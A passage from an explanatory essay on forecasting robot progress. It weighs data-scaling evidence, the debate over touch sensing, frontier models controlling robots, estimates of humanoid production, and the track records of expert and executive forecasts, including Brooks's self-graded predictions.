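Even these results are compatible with very different forecasts. If the score rose by the same amount with every doubling of data, it would reach 0.99 at about 155,000 hours. If the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law instead, reaching 0.99 would take nearly two billion hours, or over 200,000 years of video. Both curves pass through 0.30 and 0.71. Results between those points may fit one curve better, but a better fit there wouldn't establish which curve holds beyond the range tested.

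Precision makes the requirement steeper. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) examines three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking a block and rolling a ball. The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations *N*. For a fixed success rate, the number needed followed

log *N* = *a* + *b* / (*P* − *c*),

where *P* is the tolerance and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. Suppose *c* is one millimetre, and tightening the tolerance from five millimetres to three takes ten times as much data. Tightening it from three to two then takes another hundred times as much, and no amount of data gets it to one. This result comes from particular policies on three tasks, so better sensors or training methods might change the constants. But it is a good reason not to assume that a trend in folding towels also applies to connecting cables.

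The broadest evidence is Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis of 327 papers, summarised in *Physical AI* (2026). It found that robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computing power, and faster than performance on language tasks. However, researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked, so the papers may overstate the benefit of scale. *Physical AI* concludes that the evidence does not yet establish universal exponents or a reliable link between prediction error and success on a working robot.

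### Why lower prediction error may not mean reliable work

Prediction error is an average over every moment in a recording, but success at a task often depends on only a few of them. Suppose a policy is equally inaccurate at all 1,000 moments of a recording. Engineers then halve the error at the 990 moments when the hand is moving through empty space, but leave it unchanged at the ten when the hand grips a glass. The average error falls by 49.5%, but the robot may drop the glass just as often.

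A robot's mistakes also change the situations it faces next. During an error test, the model receives the correct situation at each moment, regardless of its earlier predictions. A working robot that moves two centimetres too far has to continue from there, possibly in a position that never appeared in its training data. Small errors can then accumulate until the robot fails.

A third difficulty is that a task often has several good solutions. If half the people in the recordings reach to the left of a vase and half to the right, a model can minimise its squared error by predicting the average path, which hits the vase. Generalist AI therefore uses a second measure that is better at detecting whether a model commits to one option.

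Prediction error is still useful. *EgoScale* reports that its error on human movements strongly predicted how well the robots performed. In blind comparisons on physical robots, Generalist AI found that more pretraining raised the average success rate. These results are good evidence that prediction error and robot performance usually improve together within one laboratory's system. They don't show what level of error corresponds to a 99.9% success rate, or whether more data will reduce one-in-a-thousand failures in the same way as common ones.

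### The 100,000-year data gap

Many technology leaders expect large datasets to do for robots what they did for chatbots. The Robot Report cites Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who think humanoids could replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. The best-known objection is in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines.

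Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset he knew of from people steering robots contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. If robot data accumulated at one year per calendar year, matching the amount used to train the vision-language model would take about 100,000 years.

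Goldberg doesn't think the obvious shortcuts will close the gap soon. Simulations work well for flying and walking but are unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. He proposes combining learned policies with traditional engineering to build robots that are useful now, then learning from the data they collect at work. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. This is much more than the one year in his calculation, although it all comes from a narrow kind of work.

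One of the two uncertain assumptions in this arithmetic is that collection will stay at about one year of data per year. In November 2025, Generalist AI said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data per year. At that constant rate, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years. The rate doesn't seem to have grown much at first. Over the next five months, the company's total rose from 270,000 hours to about half a million, which is still roughly 10,000 hours a week.

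The other assumption is that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it does. A household robot doesn't have to write legal briefs, but it has to deal with friction and weight, which text barely describes. Also, people recorded Generalist AI's data using wearable devices, so it isn't robot data in Goldberg's sense, and the company has to show that a robot can learn from it.

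In April 2026, Generalist AI offered its next model, GEN-1, as evidence. After about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99% on a selection of tasks, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for models without pretraining. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and folded T-shirts 86 times in a row. These runs would put the failure rates below about 0.17% for packing and 3.5% for folding if the company hadn't chosen the runs for their success. The company says it hasn't reached 99% on every task it has tried.

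Extra data probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset grew by a factor of less than two. The company had also changed its training methods, added learning from the robot's own experience and improved how the model runs. Progress may therefore be faster than a data-scaling law predicts, but the size of the dataset can't be used to date the next improvement because several causes changed at once. Generalist AI has since claimed that a newer model, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, which, if true, would further weaken the link between progress and data collection.

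If a robot trained on a few hundred years of data could reliably do unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar homes, that would refute the idea that robots need anything like 100,000 years of data. The laboratories' case would be much weaker if ten times as much data, even with larger models, brought no improvement in an independent test with fixed tasks. Computing power is unlikely to be the limit for now, because the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the computing power of the leading AI models in other fields, according to Epoch AI.

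### Whether robots need data about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objects to the kind of data as well as the amount. Enthusiasts often cite the success of machine learning with speech, images and text as a precedent. In each case, Brooks argues, engineers first turned the raw signal into a form suited to learning. Speech recognition, for example, relied on sound processing that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. People have long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

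Human hands depend heavily on touch. Their hairless skin has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which announced plans to train humanoids mainly on video of people, are collecting the wrong data.

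The experiment shows that touch makes a difficult task much easier, but the woman did eventually light the match. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot could do with cameras alone. Three months after Brooks published his argument, Physical Intelligence's robots completed the key and peanut butter tasks without force sensing, which suggests that touch isn't essential for every delicate task. But the robots failed often, so touch could still be very useful.

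Recordings of people may also contain indirect information about touch. A person who feels a glass slipping tightens their grip, so the movement reflects the sensation even if no sensor recorded it. Generalist AI says that its wearable devices capture faster, more fluid movements than teleoperation, partly because teleoperators can't feel the forces involved. A model might learn from camera images when to tighten its grip, but it can't react to a slip that doesn't show up in them.

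Brooks's case would look much weaker if a robot trained without touch data could light matches or fit small parts at human speed, using match brands and parts it had never handled. His opponents would have to reconsider if robots with touch sensors kept a large lead over otherwise identical robots without them, no matter how much video both had learned from. Some laboratories are already collecting the touch data such a comparison needs. Brooks describes a group at MIT that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove to record contact as the person works.

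### Whether frontier models could change the trend

The arguments about data and touch assume that robots will keep learning in roughly the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) questions that assumption. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Robot policies often include a small, older relative of these models to interpret instructions and recognise objects. Since that part already works well enough, better chatbots have usually done little to improve robots.

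The author suggests that this could change once frontier models pass some threshold. These models might control robots directly, supervise simpler policies, build much more accurate simulations, extract usable movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. If any of these worked without much new real-world data, progress could jump ahead of what any scaling law fitted to today's methods would predict.

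Frontier models have performed poorly in tests of direct robot control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, which published the study, and from other companies. When the models controlled a simulated robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. None of them got a collapsed simulated humanoid to stand up. The researchers paused the simulator while the models generated each response. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one every two seconds, so they would have to become about 200 to 400 times faster.

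Frontier models did better when they supervised a policy that had already learned to move the arm, but on familiar tasks every combination of model and policy did worse than the policy alone. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, did worse than two older ones because it overruled the policy too often. But the best models had some success on three new tasks that the policy could never complete by itself. A simple tool that let a model point to a spot in the camera image and learn its distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in how engineers connect the model to the robot, and they may be able to fix that faster than they can collect decades of data.

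GPT-6 Astra's narrow lead over the best robot policy in X Square Robot's simulator suggests that newer models are already getting better at controlling robots, although that simulator also paused for each decision. Phillip Isola, a researcher at MIT, writes in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that the old limitations "are starting to melt away", though he still considers such systems far less capable than dedicated ones and warns about delays and reliability. But he points out that a frontier model running in the cloud could control many kinds of existing robot without new hardware. If so, a breakthrough in frontier models would reach those robots much faster than a breakthrough in a method that needs a separate policy for each type.

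The essay acknowledges that robots may need more real-world data than any frontier model could replace. Coding agents have become very useful without dramatically accelerating robotics, which is some evidence for this. The argument would lose most of its force if several more generations of frontier models brought no improvement on a fixed set of physical tasks, and robotics companies still needed as many hours of recordings to teach a robot a new task. Success on the first day in an unfamiliar kitchen, by a policy trained entirely in a simulator built by a frontier model, would greatly strengthen the argument.

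### How fast factories could build robots

A sudden improvement in software wouldn't put a robot in every home, because somebody would have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate current output as follows:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
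| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

Extending the trend in humanoid production to 2031 gives about 75 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative, because it is much easier to double production from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing, not for useful work. The trend therefore shows growing investment and interest, but it provides almost no evidence that the robots are becoming more autonomous.

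To estimate what might happen if humanoids did become useful, Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly production had grown after past surges in demand:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
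| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable. Synthetic rubber and the drones fall outside this range, one above and one below, so the true uncertainty is wider. The wartime cases could be too optimistic, since governments could order car factories to make tanks. These cases could also be too pessimistic, because a machine that replaced human labour might attract far more money than any of these products did.

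Denain and Rivière then imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when humanoid production has reached 200,000 a year. At the historical growth rates, production would reach between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They get a lower range when they consider factories and parts. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually over two years in the West, although converting a car plant can be quicker.

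The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that lower a motor's speed to give a joint the force it needs. The world makes about three million of one important type a year and each humanoid uses about six, so current supply would allow only 500,000 humanoids a year even if all of these reducers went into humanoids. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, while simpler grippers would ease the shortage. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusually good luck.

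These estimates assume that people run the factories with little help from the new robots. Robots that could build other robots would speed up later growth, but only after factories had built the first few million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million humanoids a year would add fewer than one for every hundred of these workers each year. A forecaster who expects humanoids to replace most manual workers by 2030 must therefore expect production to grow far faster than this, even if the software is ready in 2027.

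## Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Denain and Rivière had to assume the surge in demand that starts their production estimates, because no trend shows when people will want millions of robots. Forecasters usually answer such questions with expert judgement, which can account for things that trends leave out, such as a new kind of gripper or a hostile regulator. Comparing experts' past forecasts with what happened shows how reliable their judgement is, but many forecasts about robots are too vague to check.

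### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a date, a probability, a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and a named judge to apply the rule. For example, "There is a 30% chance that a Pew survey will find humanoids in at least 1% of US homes by the end of 2030" has all four, while "Humanoids will soon be in ordinary homes" has none.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks when the first general AI system will arrive. The question includes a robotics test in which the system must assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions. One demonstration is enough, so the question is easy to settle, but a success would be little evidence of reliability. The same system must also pass several tests unrelated to robotics, so the forecast date depends on more than progress in assembly.

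Good forecasting questions are easier to write when someone already measures the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, which can be checked against METR's measurements. There is no equivalent series of measurements for robots that handle objects.

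Forecasts can also cause confusion when the panel itself judges the outcome. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would later agree that AI progress had matched a particular scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its report after readers pointed out that this share isn't the probability of the scenario. For example, an expert may expect a quarter of the panel to say that household robots have arrived, yet be quite sure that they won't have.

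With probabilities and outcomes in hand, anyone can calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Take three invented forecasts for the same year:

| Event | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
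|---|---|---|---|
| A robot sets a new sprint record | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A supermarket chain orders 1,000 humanoids | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A robot cooks dinner in a stranger's kitchen | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.41/3, or about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25. A bolder forecaster who answered 100%, 100% and 0% would get 0.33, despite leaning the right way on the same two events as the first forecaster, because the Brier score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty.

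Brooks words most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a certain year. These can't be scored in the same way, because he gives no probabilities for them and they are wrong only if the event happens early. If no robot ever carries a parcel from a van into a house, "no earlier than 2028" will be true, but so would "no earlier than 2060". Suppose Brooks meant that the event had a 10% chance of happening before 2028. He would score 0.01 if it didn't happen by then and 0.81 if it did. Even a score of 0.01 would be unimpressive if everybody else had also thought the event unlikely, so his score should be compared with those of people who disagreed with him at the time.

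### What AI researchers expected of robots

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the authors of AI papers since 2016. Its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. Each answered only some of the questions, so roughly 30 people gave dates for each robot task. The dates below are when, taken together, they thought success would be as likely as not:

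| Task | Even odds by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | About 2022 | Robots fold some garments reliably, but no public test shows them matching shop staff on speed as well |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using general-purpose robot hardware | About 2025 | No robot has shown this |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 | Apparently within reach since April 2026 |

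The running forecast was too cautious. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, the winning robot took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the organisers, which was more than six minutes faster than the human record. At that average pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. The robots had their own lane, and nobody has staged the exact race described in the survey, so a strict judge might not count the milestone as reached yet. On any reasonable reading, though, robots reached it about two years earlier than forecast.

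The laundry forecast was too optimistic by at least four years. The researchers also got the order wrong, since they expected robots to fold clothes about six years before outrunning people. This error matters more than the missed dates, because a forecaster can misjudge how fast the whole field moves and still be right about which jobs robots will take first.

The survey's dates are also less of a consensus than they seem. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three year-probability pairs. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of a robot assembling LEGO by 2030 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast gives 2030 as the 50% date, even though two of the three think robots probably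 won't be able to do it by then.

Later editions of the survey had nearly the same questions and many more respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and added wiring a new house to the list of tasks. The respondents thought this was more than ten years away, later than most of the other tasks.

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. One of its questions asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, which would have to include physical work. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) traces how the date for even odds has moved:

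| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Respondents to the same survey gave 2098 as the date when machines could fully automate every occupation, 56 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but wording would be unlikely to shift a firm view about robots by half a century. These dates show that researchers have become more optimistic, but they are poor evidence about when robots will replace electricians.

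The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six AI conferences and journals, and 10% replied. None of the six specialises in robotics, so most respondents were experts on machine learning, and many may never have tried to make a robot pick up an object. According to Portfolio, the survey also probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies.

### Brooks grades himself

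A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Another, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of one-armed and two-armed factory robots between 2012 and 2018. His current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. This experience is a good reason to take his views on hardware seriously, but he also has a commercial interest, since humanoid makers compete with Robust AI for investors and warehouse customers.

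He has graded his 2018 predictions every January without changing their original wording. In mid-2026 he closed seven more before their dates, leaving 19 open, including five for events he doesn't expect before 2050. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions that he declared correct. The seventh was that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and he admitted that he had been too optimistic.

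One of these early calls now looks less safe. Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and couldn't see how it would then quintuple in 2027. But Waymo had already tripled to 15 cities by November 2026, so it needs to grow only a little more than threefold in 2027. Brooks will probably still be right, because some of the 15 may not count and regulators could slow the company down, but he had no need to judge the prediction before its deadline.

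The biggest dispute about his record concerns "hemming and hawing", his category for things that appear to have happened, but with human help that the companies didn't promise and, in his view, don't properly disclose. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He didn't count it as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars and the cars don't always stop where he asks.

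Brooks has a point about what people expected in 2018. Companies were promising cars that would need no human help, and a service with a large remote staff has different costs. However, SAE International's definitions allow a Level 4 car to receive remote assistance, so Waymo's cars can count as driverless by the industry's usual standard. Brooks wrote "driverless" in his prediction and didn't mention remote staff. An independent judge could reasonably have ruled that he was too pessimistic by eight years.

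His critics can also object that he applies the condition unevenly. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote assistance, which he said made the test easier to pass. He thought even the easier version wouldn't happen in time, so he didn't expect the concession to hurt his score. The same concession on the 2032 prediction would have made his answer wrong. He reports both decisions openly, so readers can regrade him, but a judge with no stake in the result would be better.

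A critic could also point to a smaller possible error. Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, even one restricted to fixed stops and good weather, would come no earlier than 2021. Waymo opened its service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Brooks can argue that it wasn't in a major city because it covered suburbs, but he would again be interpreting his own forecast.

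He deserves more credit for predictions that could have failed in either direction. In 2018 he said that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the key idea. Large language models fit this well, although he admits that he had no idea what the technology would be. He also acknowledges that he was too optimistic about conversational systems with long-term memory and failed to foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. Sceptics should be cautious given that launches of such a complicated physical machine grew by 38% a year.

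Brooks's newer predictions are harder to check. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* says that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He doesn't define "pathetic", and he has since said that dexterity could improve markedly and still deserve the word. He could fix this by naming a test, such as hanging up 20 unfamiliar shirts at half human speed, and giving the probability that a commercial robot will pass it by 2036. His claim that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to work near people is easier to check, because safety bodies certify machines for such work.

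### What company leaders promised

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his account none has come true, even late. Brooks again judged the outcomes himself, and a list of confident predictions leaves out more cautious executives. Still, a forecaster who doubted every prediction on the list would have done very well.

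Elon Musk has made some of the clearest promises. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Around the start of 2026 a Tesla owner reported crossing the country without taking over, so the ability may have arrived about eight years late, in a car that a person still had to supervise. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year "for sure". Saying "for sure" implies a probability close to 100%, which gives a Brier score close to 1 if the forecast is wrong.

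Musk's later promises had shorter deadlines but weren't much more accurate. Tesla began its Austin service in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each. In October Musk said Tesla would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he reduced this to roughly 60. He also wanted the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, but it wasn't running without a driver in any of them by then.

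Sceptics have been wrong about Tesla too. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment and might never appear. Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin later that year. Brooks could reply that a small launch under federal investigation isn't "realistic deployment", so forecasts should state a number of cars or rides.

Musk's promises about humanoids have followed a similar course. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" Optimus robots working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he told investors that the robots weren't yet doing material work in Tesla's factories. So by his own account Tesla missed the 2025 goal, and the record of other humanoids at work suggests that the 2026 goal was at least premature.

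In the same month, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to robot makers, reportedly said that robots with human-level abilities would arrive in 2026. Robots have reached that level in sprinting, but with only weeks of the year left, the claim looks false for general ability because robots still fail so often in unfamiliar homes. Huang did not specify which abilities "human-level" covers, so his supporters can point to whichever task robots have mastered.

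A prediction that is much easier to check comes from the head of a humanoid company, quoted by Brooks, who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots for one country, more than the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière think the whole world might plausibly make in that year. Brooks overstates his objection that no technology has ever come close to spreading that fast, since 19% of American adults owned a tablet computer within two years of the iPad's launch. A better reason to doubt that a $20,000 robot will spread as quickly is that a tablet cost a few hundred dollars and worked out of the box.

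### What expertise improves

The best-known study of past AI predictions is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts' dates, and people often cite this to show that expertise is worthless. But in 2016 Grace found that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even without the error, similar dates wouldn't have shown that the two groups were equally accurate, because most of the dates hadn't arrived.

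Recent forecasts about AI software have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Todd also graded his own forecasts, but he does not appear to have favored himself, since he concluded that they had been too slow.

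Other evidence is more mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known tests of AI models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast on AI research benchmarks was mostly accurate, but those forecasters were looking only about a year ahead, at tests with published scores. Predictions about household robots in 2035 are harder to make because they look further ahead and aren't about tests with published scores.

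Todd's correction would have failed badly for driverless cars. In 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis the next year, but the first Cybercabs didn't arrive until 2026, and Tesla is still nowhere near a million. Software companies can release a new model to everybody at once, while a robotaxi company needs vehicles, depots, permits and years of crash data. Someone who applied the record of chatbots to robots would probably expect them too soon. T-shirt folding might arrive earlier than the record of robotaxis suggests, because it can tolerate far more mistakes.

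People who have built robots seem better at identifying what will cause trouble. Brooks said in 2018 that dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030 and that homes were hard for robots because of steps and clutter. Both remain serious obstacles. Holson's household challenges also targeted real weaknesses, but he had no good way to tell how long each weakness would last.

Experienced roboticists are also good at remembering the work that comes after a demonstration. Brooks distinguishes the speeds of research, hype and large-scale deployment, and most of his successful predictions are about deployment. Outsiders tend to overlook this work because a video of a robot doing a chore doesn't show the repairs, safety approvals and customer support that a product needs. Even for deployment, experience is more reliable for judging whether a forecast is too early or too late than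 for predicting a date. A forecaster in 2018 could have predicted from experience that robotaxis would take longer than the executives claimed, but not how fast Waymo would grow once its service was running.

An expert's list of obstacles is therefore often more useful than the date they predict. If a roboticist says home robots are ten years away because they can't recover from dropping things, a forecaster can watch for robots that do recover. The estimate should change once robots overcome the obstacle, as Holson's did.

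### Market forecasts

Investment banks also forecast robot sales. In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast a humanoid market of $38 billion in 2035, with 1.4 million robots shipped that year. In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast $5 trillion a year by 2050, with about a billion humanoids in use. Such estimates typically multiply the number of jobs robots could do by the share companies are expected to automate and by a price.

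The banks assume, without testing it independently, that the robots will work and that prices will fall steeply, then calculate how much customers might spend. Factories could easily make the 1.4 million robots in Goldman's forecast, since Denain and Rivière think the world could make that many by 2030, but that doesn't mean customers will have a reason to buy them. Goldman's forecast for the 2035 market also grew more than sixfold in a little over a year, from a starting point of $6 billion.

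## Criticism of speculative commentary, and the replies

Many other writers assume, as the investment banks do, that robots will work, but unlike the banks they don't calculate anything. Speculative commentary means claims about what future robots will be able to do, or how they will change society, that rest mainly on a scenario, an analogy or intuition. It can be hopeful, such as a claim that humanoids will free everyone from housework, or alarmed, such as a warning that they will put every warehouse worker out of a job.

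Adrian Currie, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that speculation can contribute to successful science and asks when it is justified. Critics have identified several ways speculation goes wrong, some of which also apply to the critics' own forecasts.

### Judging a robot by one performance

Brooks (2017) lists seven mistakes that people make when they predict the future of AI and robots. One is to confuse performance with competence, as spectators may do when they watch a robot sprint. Judging people's competence from their performance usually works, since someone who folds a shirt neatly can probably hang one up. But skills that go together in people don't necessarily go together in robots. Physical Intelligence's robots folded an inside-out T-shirt, but by January 2026 nobody had claimed Holson's medal for hanging up a dress shirt.

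Success at a task is stronger evidence of general ability when the same model can learn many different tasks. Physical Intelligence's model learned ten of Holson's tasks, but each new one took further training.

Brooks also criticises forecasts that aren't based on any demonstrated performance. In September 2017, he came across a news story predicting that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. The story implied that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks objected that no robots were doing this work and that nobody had realistically demonstrated it. He exaggerated a little, since robotic lawn mowers were already on sale, but mowing is only part of a groundskeeper's job. The earliest date in the story is now less than a year away, and nothing in the record of working robots suggests that 95% of these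 jobs are about to disappear.

### First steps and easy tasks

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, uses the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. She takes the term from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

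The fallacious argument, applied to robots, is that robots can fold towels, which is housework, so they are on their way to doing the rest of the housework. This follows only if the remaining chores need more of what towel folding needed, such as more recordings and bigger models. They may also need abilities that folding towels doesn't, such as noticing that a child has left a toy on the stairs.

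Some first steps do lead to further progress, however. Waymo got permission to test driverless cars in five communities in 2018 and served 15 cities eight years later. The mistake is to assume without evidence that an ability will extend to harder cases. Tests in unfamiliar homes, such as those of π0.5, can show how far a robot's abilities extend.

Mitchell also argues that people misjudge which tasks are hard. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. But people can hold a wet glass without dropping or breaking it, and without thinking about it, and this is still difficult for a robot. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained that evolution has had a billion years to refine perception and movement, so we don't notice how much they involve.

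Forecasters can use Moravec's explanation to help identify tasks that are harder than they look, but not to estimate how long those tasks will stay hard. In 2021, Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved harder than many people expected. ChatGPT came out the following year, while general housekeeping robots still struggle in unfamiliar homes.

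Names can mislead people too. Mitchell cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether it still seemed to understand anything. Mitchell finds the same problem in tests that researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. Such confusion can also make machines look worse than they are, as when reporters treated a low score on BEHAVIOR-1K's simulated chores as a failure of real humanoids.

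### When "if" becomes "then"

In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticises debates about the ethics of nanotechnology, but his argument applies equally to robots. In one of his examples, people suppose that machines will increasingly act on their own, and conclude that we must change the criminal law to hold machines responsible. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", because it treats a possibility as a problem that needs attention now and skips the question of whether the "if" will come true.

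Nordmann accepts some conditionals. If current warming continues, he writes, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People respond by asking whether the warming will continue and whether they can prevent it. These are questions about the present and the past, so evidence can help answer them. Nordmann also distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from what people can build. A humanoid that repairs pipes as well as a plumber would break no law of physics, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to make one.

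Nordmann's other main objection is that ethical concern is scarce, so people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures when present technologies need it. The Soft Machines blog post *Against nanoethics* describes this as an opportunity cost. For example, a parliamentary committee that spends a month on the legal rights of humanoids can't spend that month on who may look through the cameras of home robots already on sale.

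The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, arguing that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, people should concentrate on whatever matters most, which may include preparing for an unlikely event if its consequences would be bad enough.

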